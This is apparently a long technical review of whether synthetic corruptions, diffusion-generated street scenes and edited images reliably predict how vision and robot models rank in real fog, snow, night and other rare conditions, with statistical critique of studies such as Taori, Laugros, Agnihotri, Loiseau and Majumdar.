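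In one pair of models from their results, a 16-point gain in accuracy on corrupted images came with little gain on real ones. A ResNeXt network with ordinary training classified 49.7% of corrupted images correctly. The same network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, augmentations that may resemble some of the test corruptions, classified 65.6% correctly. Its effective robustness on the real images of ImageNetV2 rose by about 0.6 points, from −0.3 to just under 0.3.

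Individual corruptions were no more dependable. In the publicly released corrupted images, brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56. The correlation was only 0.34 when Taori and colleagues applied the brightness corruption themselves without saving the images as compressed JPEG files. Training a ResNet-50 on brightened images raised its effective robustness only slightly, from −0.36 to −0.28.

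A developer who only wants the highest score in fog doesn't need to correct for general quality, because the model that scores best in fog is the right choice whatever the reason for its score. Effective robustness is useful to a developer who already knows each model's clear-weather score and needs to know whether a corruption test adds any information to it.

### A better choice of corruptions

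In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued that the corruptions in the usual benchmarks were poorly chosen. For example, if a benchmark contains five kinds of noise and one change of colour, its average score mostly measures resistance to noise.

They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one corruption in each pair helps with the other. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and a network trained on noise keeps 60%. Noise training then gains 10 points and blur training gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. The overlap score is the average of this ratio and the matching ratio for how much blur training helps with noise.

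A clustering algorithm used these scores to sort the corruptions into six categories, most of them easy to recognise, such as blurs, spatial transformations and changes in lighting. Laugros and colleagues checked the categories with 21 models, 15 with special training or design and six ordinary versions of the same networks. Across these models, the accuracy drops for two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

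They then built thousands of benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from chosen categories. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' average accuracy drop with their drop on five real datasets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, and two sets of drawings and other artistic renditions. The table gives the average correlation over the five:

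| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| Two from each of three categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| One from each of six categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| Three from each of four categories | 12 | 0.720 |
| Two from each of six categories | 12 | 0.740 |
| Three from each of six categories | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

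Covering more categories helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Keeping the categories similar in size also helped. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions to make some categories much larger than others, the average for 12 corruptions fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

The improvement over ImageNet-C, from 0.702 to 0.748, is modest. It doesn't hold on ImageNetV2, where the balanced selections had a correlation of 0.785 and ImageNet-C had 0.857.

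That 0.857 also seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.24 with the same real dataset and many of the same corruptions. The two studies used different models and different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that is typical for models of similar quality. They say that comparing drops fairly requires models with similar accuracy on ordinary images and that theirs meet this condition, but their models range from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 with extensive additional training. In Taori and colleagues' tests, these two scored 69.8% and 84.2% on ordinary images and lost 35 and 21 points on corrupted ones. Part of the higher correlation may therefore come from better models losing less on every test.

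### Fifteen corruptions and four real conditions

Neither study compared an artificial condition with its real counterpart. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) did so for street scenes. They tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and compared each model's mIoU on Cityscapes validation images, altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, to its mIoU on ACDC's real photographs.

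Each corruption has five severity settings. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the third, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. For Cityscapes, they list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features from the image). The oldest architecture is U-Net, from 2015, and the newest backbone is InternImage, from 2023.

The intervals in the table below don't come from the paper. They use a standard approximation, which treats the 26 combinations as independent.

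| Corrupted images | Real images | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the models share a design. Six are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage.

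The result for the average doesn't depend much on how Agnihotri and colleagues measured performance. The correlation was slightly higher when they used each model's score on its worst corruption instead of its average. With two other measures of segmentation accuracy, the correlations for the average and the worst corruption ranged from 0.688 to 0.858.

Results for single conditions vary much more. Artificial snow ranked the models well for real snow, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the two look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, falling well below the 0.78 that clear-weather scores reached in Loiseau and colleagues' comparison of 40 other models. One likely reason is that the artificial fog does not depend on distance. Brightness was an unlikely substitute for night because the standard version makes photographs lighter. None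 of the 15 corruptions corresponds to ACDC's rain.

Artificial frost predicted how models perform in real fog better than artificial fog did. The frost corruption overlays a partly transparent picture of frost on the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that it may affect models in a similar way to fog. That is possible, but they compared several pairings using few models, and the intervals for frost and fog overlap, so this result doesn't establish that frosted images are a good test for fog.

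The low correlation for fog may not be due entirely to the corruption. ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in country and camera, and some models may be more robust to these changes than others, which would alter the models' ranking on the real photographs even if the artificial fog were perfect.

### Why the average can succeed where the matching corruption fails

An average over noise, blur and compression can predict performance in real weather better than artificial fog predicts performance in real fog. A simple invented model shows how.

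Suppose a vision model's score on images with one type of corruption is the sum of its general quality, which affects every test equally, and a part specific to that corruption. Across models, general quality has a standard deviation of 5 mIoU points, and each corruption-specific part has a standard deviation of 10. The score in a real condition is general quality plus a part specific to that condition, which has a standard deviation of 3.5. All the specific parts are independent, so scores on corrupted images help predict the score in the real condition only through general quality.

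The variances are the squares of these numbers: 25, 100 and 12.25. The correlation between one corruption and the real condition is

25 / √((25 + 100) × (25 + 12.25)) = 0.37.

Averaging 15 corruptions divides the variance of their specific parts by 15, so the correlation becomes

25 / √((25 + 100/15) × (25 + 12.25)) = 0.73.

These figures are close to the measured 0.349 for fog and 0.759 for the average, although nothing in the example represents fog. Averaging cancels out the effects specific to each corruption and leaves the model's general quality, which also helps in real weather.

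Real corruptions aren't completely independent, so their peculiarities cancel less thoroughly. But many have little in common, as the correlation of 0.10 between Laugros and colleagues' categories shows. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, compared how far each of 23 corruptions lowered the performance of various models. Here too, most corruptions weren't closely related, and only eight of the 253 pairs had a Spearman correlation above 0.80.

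Agnihotri and colleagues compared their average with scores on all four of ACDC's conditions together, so the comparison also hides how a model's performance varies across real conditions. A model that is unusually bad in fog but good in snow could have an ordinary score overall.

A developer concerned with one trigger condition often needs to know how a model performs in that condition specifically. Suppose two models are equally good in general, but one misses pale vehicles when contrast falls. The average over 15 corruptions wouldn't indicate which model will do better in fog. It can help the developer reject generally weak models, but a clear-weather test may do that just as well. For a flooded street, the developer couldn't use a matching corruption instead of the average, because none of the 15 resembles a flood.

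### Is the average a "reliable proxy"?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions, because corruptions are a "reliable proxy" for them. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the claim to "relative analysis" and acknowledge that corruptions are not reliable for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, repeats the stronger claim. It describes the correlations for fog and brightness as weak, yet counts them as further support for using corruptions instead of collecting real images.

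The evidence is reasonable only for roughly ranking a varied group of segmentation models for a mixture of bad weather and darkness. Even there, much of the agreement could come from the wide spread in model quality. Two tests can easily agree that a network from 2023 beats one from 2015, but a developer is more likely to be choosing among recent models of similar quality.

In the invented example, if the standard deviation of general quality is 2 points instead of 5 and nothing else changes, the correlation for the average falls from 0.73 to 0.30. The corrupted images are just as realistic as before, but the models differ less in general quality, the one thing both tests measure.

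Some evidence suggests that general quality plays this role in segmentation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* finds that models with higher scores on ordinary images also tend to do better on their worst corruption, and that models with transformer backbones, a newer design, do better on both. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the raw scores, without first subtracting the performance that clear-weather scores would predict. Someone could apply Taori and colleagues' method, which makes this subtraction, to the same models. If the correlation stayed near 0.76, corrupted images would be adding information about robustness, but if it fell towards zero, they would mostly be repeating the clear-weather test.

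The strong result for snow needs a similar check. If performance on artificial snow predicts performance in real snow much better than in real fog or at night, the artificial snow probably captures something specific to snow. If it predicts all three equally well, it may just measure how good a model is overall.

Severity could also change the answer. A very mild corruption leaves the clear-weather order almost unchanged, while a very severe one can make every model fail, leaving no order to compare. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, object detectors failed almost completely under a depth-aware version of fog. The paper tested these detectors only on artificial corruptions, so it offers no evidence on whether their ranking carries over to real weather.

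Making corruptions look more like real weather also doesn't establish that models will rank the same way in real conditions. *CrowdCC* adjusted its artificial rain and snow until certain measurements of the images fell within the range for real photographs. It states that this checks only appearance, not whether the ranking carries over.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found that some models changed rank order between artificial and real conditions. It tested 23 openly available models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness and others filmed in the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B in all four artificial conditions but lost to it in all four real ones. Its lead on the artificial videos ranged from 0.5 percentage points in fog to 3.7 in snow.

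Two models can swap places between the artificial and real tests even if the results agree well across all 23. He and colleagues also used different videos and questions for the two tests, so the corruptions may not have caused the reversal. A cleaner test would keep the place, camera and task the same. Researchers could nearly achieve this by adding artificial fog to the clear photographs that accompany ACDC's foggy ones.

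## Comparisons across models: scenes from generative models against real conditions

Developers can already rank models for a rare condition using the ordinary clear-weather test set, so a generated set is worth building only if it better predicts how models rank in the real condition. Loiseau and colleagues made this comparison for five conditions in a paper first posted in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024.

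In one study, researchers tuned a diffusion model only on clear-weather Cityscapes photographs, then used it to generate street scenes from prompts for fog, rain, snow, night and India. They scored 40 segmentation models on these scenes. To check the scores, they ran the same models on real photographs from ACDC and the Indian Driving Dataset, neither of which they had used to generate the scenes.

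### The clear-weather baseline

The table shows how closely each test's scores correlated with the models' scores on real photographs of the condition. The default generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the larger one was its successor, SDXL.

| Condition | Clear Cityscapes photographs | Default generator | Larger generator | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 | |
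| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (physical simulator), 0.70 (rule-based corruption) |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (GAN) |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (GAN) |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (GAN) |

For fog and India, images from the default generator predicted real scores no better than clear photographs did, so building those sets would not have helped a developer. At night, the generated images more than doubled the correlation with real scores. If real scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in predicting them at night is 9.2 points from clear-weather scores and 5.3 from generated scores. In fog, the two errors are about the same, at 6.3 and 6.4 points.

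With rule-based corruptions, a high correlation may only show that some models are better than others at everything. At night, however, clear-weather scores account for about 15% of the variation in real scores (0.39²) and generated night scores account for 72%, so most of what the generated scores predict can't come from the quality that the clear-weather test measures.

Scores on generated night scenes may still reflect something broader than how well a model handles darkness. Loiseau and colleagues list real night scores for the best model of each of seven designs. The four designs based on convolutional networks scored between 0.118 and 0.166, while the three based on transformers (SegFormer, SETR and Segmenter) scored between 0.306 and 0.402. A generated test that only separated these two groups would still correlate highly with real scores. Suppose 12 of 40 models, the number from those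 three transformer families, beat the rest by an average of 20 points on real images and 10 on generated ones. Suppose also that within each group, real and generated scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. The correlation across all 40 models would still be 0.77.

Separating the groups is useful because the clear-weather test does it badly, but someone choosing between two transformers needs to know the correlation among transformers. Loiseau and colleagues report that larger models within a family tend to do better on the generated images, which agrees with earlier findings on real ones. It would also help to check whether generated snow images predict scores on real night images as well as generated night images do. If so, the generated images would be measuring general robustness to unfamiliar images.

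### Choosing a generator without real images

SDXL did much better than the default generator on fog and India, slightly better on rain, and slightly worse on snow and night. With 40 models, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from 0.73 to 0.92, so the small differences between generators could be due to chance. The night improvement over clear photographs is far too large to be chance. SDXL's improvement in fog, from 0.78 to 0.89, is close to the limit of what chance could produce. Testing these improvements properly would also require the correlation between scores on clear photographs and scores on generated images.

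Loiseau and colleagues could identify the best fog generator, which had a correlation of 0.89, only because they had the real images in ACDC. A developer with no real images of fog would have had to choose between generators scoring 0.77 and 0.89 without knowing which was better, so the 0.89 alone doesn't show that generated fog works.

The physical simulator's 0.82 is a good result for an older method, and Loiseau and colleagues say that a better simulator might do better than their own images. The GAN did almost as well as the diffusion models in rain, snow and night, but unlike them it needs real photographs of the condition.

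Loiseau and colleagues also varied the number of generated images up to 2,000 and found that about 500 gave a stable correlation. This is a practical guide to how many images are needed to rank models, but a test for rare failures needs more, because a model that fails on one image in 1,000 will probably show no failures in 500. The correlation may have stabilized partly because Cityscapes has only 500 validation images, so the generator has to reuse street layouts beyond that number.

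### Two results for the same kind of artificial fog

For fog, the rule-based corruption had a lower correlation (0.70) than the unaltered photographs (0.78). Its correlation was still twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for artificial fog on Cityscapes, also checked against ACDC.

Some of the difference could be due to chance. If the models were independent, samples of 40 and 26 models with the same underlying correlation would differ this much about 6% of the time. Chance differences this large are more likely when models share a design.

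The two studies also tested different models. Agnihotri and colleagues included U-Net, Mask2Former and InternImage. Loiseau and colleagues' 40 models include none of these, but do include SETR, Segmenter, ConvNeXt and several small, fast networks. If the 40 vary more in quality, that alone would raise their correlation. The correlation between clear-weather and real-fog scores is missing for Agnihotri and colleagues' models. If it were also around 0.35, their low result would reflect the choice of models more than the fog.

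Severity is another possible cause, since Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle severity setting. In Loiseau and colleagues' collection, the ranking of models in clear weather already predicted their ranking in real fog well. A corruption too weak to change the clear-weather ranking could therefore reach a correlation close to 0.78 without resembling fog.

Testing both collections at several severities would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does that, neither figure is a reason for developers to use this corruption instead of the clear photographs to rank models for fog.

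### What the average hides

The correlations so far are for mIoU, which averages over classes. Loiseau and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each class separately:

| Class | India | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Wall | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pole | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Sky | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
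| Person | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Rider | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Car | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Bus | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Bicycle | −0.16 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

A model's score on walls in generated fog was almost uncorrelated with its score on walls in real fog. For bicycles in India, the correlation was slightly negative. The per-class correlation averaged over all 19 classes was 0.46 in fog and 0.63 at night, well below the 0.77 and 0.85 for mIoU. mIoU averages over classes, which cancels out errors specific to each one, much as averaging over 15 corruptions does.

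Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian photographs and buses are rare at night, which makes the scores for those classes noisy. Sky may have a different problem, since there is little difference between models to predict if nearly all of them label it well.

This matters most to a developer worried about a particular failure. Someone choosing a model to detect cyclists in fog would learn very little from the generated images, because the correlation for the "rider" class is only 0.27. For pedestrians in fog it is 0.56, which still leaves prediction errors 83% as large as those from guessing the average for every model. The class results cover only generated images, so a test on clear photographs might rank the models for foggy pedestrians better or worse than the generated images do.

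### Scores that are too low in fog and too high at night

Loiseau and colleagues' scatter plots also show how far absolute scores on generated images are from those on real images. In fog, the 40 models scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on generated images and 0.5 to 0.8 on real ones. At night, they scored roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on generated images and from near 0 to 0.4 on real ones. A developer who used the generated-image scores as estimates of real performance would reject usable models for fog and overestimate weak models at night.

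The errors also distort the comparison between conditions. Scores on real fog and real night images barely overlap, but scores on the generated images overlap heavily. The generated images would still suggest that night is harder, but wouldn't show how much harder.

Loiseau and colleagues give exact figures for four of the models in snow:

| Model | Clear photographs | Generated snow | Real snow |
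|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.695 | 0.344 | 0.366 |
| DeepLab | 0.808 | 0.407 | 0.450 |
| SegFormer | 0.809 | 0.439 | 0.573 |
| SETR | 0.769 | 0.465 | 0.617 |

The four models rank in the same order on generated snow as on real snow, whereas on clear photographs SETR, the best model in real snow, ranks third. However, the gap between real and generated scores grows from 0.022 for MobileNet to 0.152 for SETR. The best model leads the worst by 0.121 on generated snow and 0.251 on real snow, so the generated test shows less than half of what a developer would gain by choosing SETR over the worst model.

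The generator probably causes part of this. It redraws the whole street, and the default version works at only 512 by 512 pixels, so small objects must lose some detail. Models that perform well in real snow may then score lower because the signs and poles are badly drawn. A developer could measure this effect by generating the same streets with a clear-weather prompt and scoring the models on those images, similar to the reconstruction control that Yin and colleagues used.

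### Correcting a model's confidence

For each pixel, a segmentation model gives a probability for each class, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If it is right on 70% of the pixels where its confidence is 90%, it is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups pixels by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

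Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides a model's raw class scores by a number T, the temperature, before an exponential formula turns them into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% without the correction and 82% with T = 2. The predicted class doesn't change, so neither does mIoU.

Loiseau and colleagues used generated images of each condition to choose temperatures for scaling the models' confidence, then measured expected calibration error (ECE) on real images. The error fell for 37 of the 40 models in fog, all 40 in rain, 38 in snow, 36 at night and 29 in India. These counts include models that improved only slightly, whose corrected confidence may still have been inaccurate. Compared with temperatures chosen on generated images, those chosen on real images of the condition reduced the error more, and those chosen on clear Cityscapes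 photographs did clearly worse.

The comparison with real images isn't quite even, because Loiseau and colleagues used the generated images to set a separate temperature for each class and the real images to set a single temperature per model. A single temperature set from the generated images also improved calibration. Separate temperatures worked better than a single one for the more robust models and worse for the weaker ones.

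A further experiment suggests that the images don't need to show the right condition. Loiseau and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a varied list of cities and kinds of weather, and generated 64 images for each of the 28 answers, which included "Cairo" and "tornado". Temperatures chosen on this mixture improved every model's calibration in fog, rain, snow and at night. Calibration in rain still improved for every model after the researchers removed the rain images. The correction may therefore mostly make models less confident about unfamiliar pictures. That is useful for scenes such as a flooded street, but it makes successful calibration in rain weak evidence that the generated rain resembles real rain.

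### Objects that the model was never taught

A road may also contain something outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as a sofa or a zebra. The model can't label such an object correctly, but it can be uncertain about it. Loiseau and colleagues painted unusual objects into Cityscapes photographs and tested whether models ranked the same on this ability as they did with real unusual objects. The real photographs came from RoadAnomaly21, part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.

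They measured uncertainty in two ways. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. MaxLogit uses the model's highest raw class score, with a low value meaning that no known class fits well. For each, they calculated four standard measures of how well uncertainty separates the unknown object from the rest of the picture, and correlated the models' results on generated and real images. They did this for all 23,040 images and for the 656 that curators had picked for realism:

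| Measure of separation | Entropy, curated | Entropy, all | MaxLogit, curated | MaxLogit, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at 95% true positives | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Precision-recall, ordinary pixels as the target | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Precision-recall, object pixels as the target | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

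Curation improved every correlation. The largest improvement was for entropy with object pixels as the target, which is close to what a developer wants to know about a sofa in the road. But the models' average entropy on the objects had a correlation of 0.94 with the average on real images whether or not the generated set was curated, so a developer who checked only that average would have concluded that curation was unnecessary.

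Models may react to traces of the editing rather than to the object painted into the image. As a control, Loiseau and colleagues painted in cars, which the models were trained to recognize. The models responded to these much as they did to real cars, and very differently from how they responded to unknown objects, so editing traces probably don't explain the result.

The absolute scores were again unreliable. With entropy, false-positive rates ran from about 0.20 to 0.45 on generated images and from about 0.2 to 0.9 on real ones. They differ partly because the real photographs also have unfamiliar backgrounds, which confuse the weaker models, while the generated objects are painted into Cityscapes streets. Loiseau and colleagues also don't compare these correlations with how well ordinary clear-weather Cityscapes scores predict a model's handling of unknown objects.

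This part of the work has since become part of a public benchmark, the 2024 BRAVO challenge. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), an entrant's report, the benchmark includes 656 Cityscapes images with 26 kinds of inserted object. It also includes images with artificial lens flare and raindrops on the lens, but it uses ACDC's real photographs for fog, night, rain and snow. The organisers' report, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024), lists a rule against using generative models to make extra training data. This helps to stop entrants from training their models on the quirks of a similar generator.

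### Gen4Seg: editing one attribute at a time

Gen4Seg, the 2026 system of Yin and colleagues, starts from everyday photographs instead of street scenes. One model captions the photograph, a language model changes the caption, for example from "a white and red train" to "a white and blue train", and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. The edits change an object's colour or material, or the weather or artistic style of the whole picture. Gen4Seg can also shrink or move an object and fill in the background behind it.

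An automatic filter then checks that each edit matches its new description, a second removes doubtful pixel labels, and people pick the best images. The result is two test sets. Pascal-EA has 805 source photographs for the appearance edits, and COCO-EA has 2,879. These are the average mIoU scores of 13 models:

| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 0.446 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 0.832 | 0.439 |
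| New colour | 0.805 | 0.419 |
| New material | 0.600 | 0.392 |
| New weather | 0.796 | 0.375 |
| New style | 0.762 | 0.356 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to changes in material. This is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA weather and style both lower the average more, and material is not the worst change for any of the 13 models. The labels may also partly explain the Pascal-EA result. The instructions for material edits include turning "a cat" into "a wooden cat sculpture", and it is debatable whether a model that doesn't label a sculpture as a cat has made a mistake.

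On both sets, transformers and newer models that accept class names as text generally kept more of their accuracy under appearance edits than convolutional networks. That pattern largely disappeared when objects shrank or moved. At the strongest shrinking setting on Pascal-EA, scores for all five models that Yin and colleagues tested fell from between 0.67 and 0.79 to between 0.10 and 0.21. A driving system has to find objects that look small because they are far away, so shrinking is a more relevant test for it than changing a train's color to blue.

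Yin and colleagues don't report how well scores on edited images correlate with scores on real images of the same change. Their table does give scores on the original and weather-edited images, and across the 13 models these have a correlation of 0.99 on Pascal-EA and 0.96 on COCO-EA. A developer who only wanted to rank these models would have got almost the same order from the unedited photographs.

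One explanation is that real bad weather doesn't change the order of these models much on everyday photographs with large objects. Another is that the edits are too mild, or the filters too strict, to reveal changes that real weather would cause. The ranking of Loiseau and colleagues' models changed drastically on real night scenes, so such changes can happen, but those were different models and pictures. Telling which explanation is right would require real photographs of everyday objects in bad weather.

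Yin and colleagues checked their generated weather against real data in two ways. By measures of image similarity, most of it is closer to real photographs than Loiseau and colleagues' is. They also added generated weather to Cityscapes training images and tested the models on ACDC. The average mIoU over ACDC's four conditions rose from 0.415 to 0.467 for HRNet and from 0.470 to 0.510 for SegFormer. HRNet's score at night rose from 0.189 to 0.286, but its score on clear Cityscapes images fell from 0.705 to 0.658.

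These gains suggest that the edits capture something real about bad weather, unlike the simulated fog that did not improve Mohamed and Huang's detectors. But images can be useful for training without being accurate enough for testing. For example, Loiseau and colleagues found that curating their inserted objects helped testing but made almost no difference when they trained models to detect unknown objects.

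Yin and colleagues describe Gen4Seg as a complement to real data and advise checking its findings against real images. They had to leave out people and animals facing the camera because the diffusion model distorts faces. Anyone adapting the method to test pedestrian detection would have to solve that problem first.

### Floods and fires

Loiseau and colleagues also generated images of streets with floods, burning buildings, autumn leaves and sun glare. They show the images beside the output of three models, and SegFormer-B5 visibly does better than Semantic-FPN and MobileNetV3. They didn't compare these results with real photographs, and they give no scores or correlations.

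They add that the three models' Cityscapes scores are similar, which would make the pictures evidence of something the ordinary test misses. But in their snow example, MobileNet is 11 points behind SegFormer on clear photographs, so SegFormer would also have come out ahead on the ordinary test.

Flooding also causes a problem with labels, because the label map still marks the flooded street as road and Cityscapes has no class for water. A model that labels deep water as road therefore scores well, although a car that acted on that label might drive into the water.

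The five conditions with real images offer some indirect evidence about floods. The default generator's lowest correlation among them was 0.71. If floods were exchangeable with those conditions, the correlation for floods would have about a one-in-six chance of being lower than that. This assumption is optimistic for something as rare as a flood. Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated tests first, to drop weak prototypes before paying for real trials. That is a reasonable use for floods, as long as the developer doesn't drop a model over a small difference in score.

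## Robot trials that checked predictions from edited images

In a robot laboratory, researchers can create a rare condition themselves to check a prediction. For example, they can edit a picture to show a higher table, predict from the edited picture how often a robot will succeed at that height, then raise the real table and count the robot's successes. Checking generated night scenes, by contrast, requires existing photographs of real streets at night.

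The robots in this section are mostly arms that pick up and move objects on a table. A neural network called a policy turns camera images into movements. A trial is one attempt at a task.

### What a physical trial adds

A robot trial measures what the developer cares about, such as whether the arm picked up the right toy. It doesn't depend on labels carried over from a source image, which may be wrong for the edited image. It also includes the effects of small mistakes, because a clumsy movement changes the camera's next images.

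In a laboratory, researchers can also change one thing at a time, which they can't do when comparing Cityscapes with ACDC. If they change the table but keep the same arm, cameras and task, a clear fall in success is probably due to the table.

The drawback of robot trials is the money and time they take. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes the expense of robot stations, hardware and labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, testing two policies 20 times in each of twelve conditions takes about 19 hours, not counting the time to build the altered scenes. Halving the random error takes four times as many trials, or about 77 hours.

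Some scenes are also too dangerous to set up often. A developer may want to know whether a robot will leave broken glass on the floor or put plastic on a hot stove, but a trial could injure someone or damage the robot.

### RoboART: predicting success from the first frame

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced the RoboART method and tested it on a robot arm that grasps blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a table with a pink surface. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations. The hybrid policy switches between planned movements and continuous visual control, while the plain diffusion policy uses visual control throughout. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under normal conditions.

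RoboART doesn't simulate the robot's movements. It estimates how unfamiliar the scene looks to the policy at the start of a trial:

1. Take the first camera frames of demonstrations held out from training. Have an image editor add the change, such as a person beside the table, and make four versions of each edit. A vision-language model picks the best version, or discards the frame if none follows the instruction.
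2. Feed each edited frame to the policy and record its internal representation, the list of numbers from which the policy works out its movements. Measure how far this list is from those for normal training frames.
3. Do the same for unedited held-out frames, and set a threshold so that the share of these frames beyond it matches the policy's normal failure rate.
4. Count the edited frames beyond the threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus their share.

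In the simplest version, the distance for a frame *o* is

s(o) = minᵢ [1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)],

where φ(o) is the policy's representation of the frame and the oᵢ are normal training frames. The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Majumdar and colleagues averaged the distances to the five or ten nearest normal frames instead of using only the nearest.

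With *n* held-out normal frames and a normal success rate *R*, the threshold τ is the distance in position (n + 1)R, rounded up, when the frames' distances are sorted from smallest to largest. The prediction is then

predicted success = 1 − (edited frames with s(o) > τ) / (all edited frames).

Suppose there are 100 held-out frames and the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. The cutoff is the 66th smallest distance among those frames, because 101 × 0.65 = 65.65, which rounds up to 66. Suppose that distance is 0.12. If 90 of 100 edited frames showing a higher table have distances above 0.12, the predicted success rate is 10%. If 38 of 100 edited frames showing a person beside the table are above the cutoff, the predicted rate is 62%.

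### Twelve changes and more than 500 trials

Majumdar and colleagues made predictions for twelve changes, using 100 edited frames for each. Three changed the colour of the light and three the colour of the table surface. Four added a distracting object (a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle), one placed a person close to the table, and one changed the table's height. They then set up each change and ran each policy at least 20 times, more than 500 trials in total.

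Changing the table height cut the hybrid policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted this order, though Majumdar and colleagues point out that someone might well have guessed the opposite, because the training demonstrations already included objects in many positions. RoboART also identified coloured light and coloured surfaces as moderately harmful to this policy, and blue light as worse for the plain policy than for the hybrid one.

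The table gives the accuracy over all twelve changes. The last two rows come from a check in which Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited frames with real first frames from the trials:

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited frames: mean error in success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Edited frames: Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Real frames: mean error in success rate | 0.20 | 0.21 |
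| Real frames: Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The measured success rates are uncertain. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. Even a method that predicted every true rate perfectly would differ from the measured rates by about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's mean error of 0.10 is therefore close to the error expected from perfect predictions.

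Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of up to 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is reasonable for a single condition but not for an average over twelve, because chance rarely produces errors that large in so many conditions at once. After allowing for noise, the typical error for the plain policy is still about 0.17, so a prediction of 50% could mean a real rate of 33% or 67%.

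The success rate under normal conditions is another source of error, because it was estimated from only 30 trials and has a standard error of about 0.09. This rate sets the threshold, so an error in it shifts all twelve predictions in the same direction.

The rank correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only twelve conditions. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.94 for the hybrid policy and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the plain one. Both results are good evidence that the method orders the conditions better than chance, but the intervals are too wide to establish how much better.

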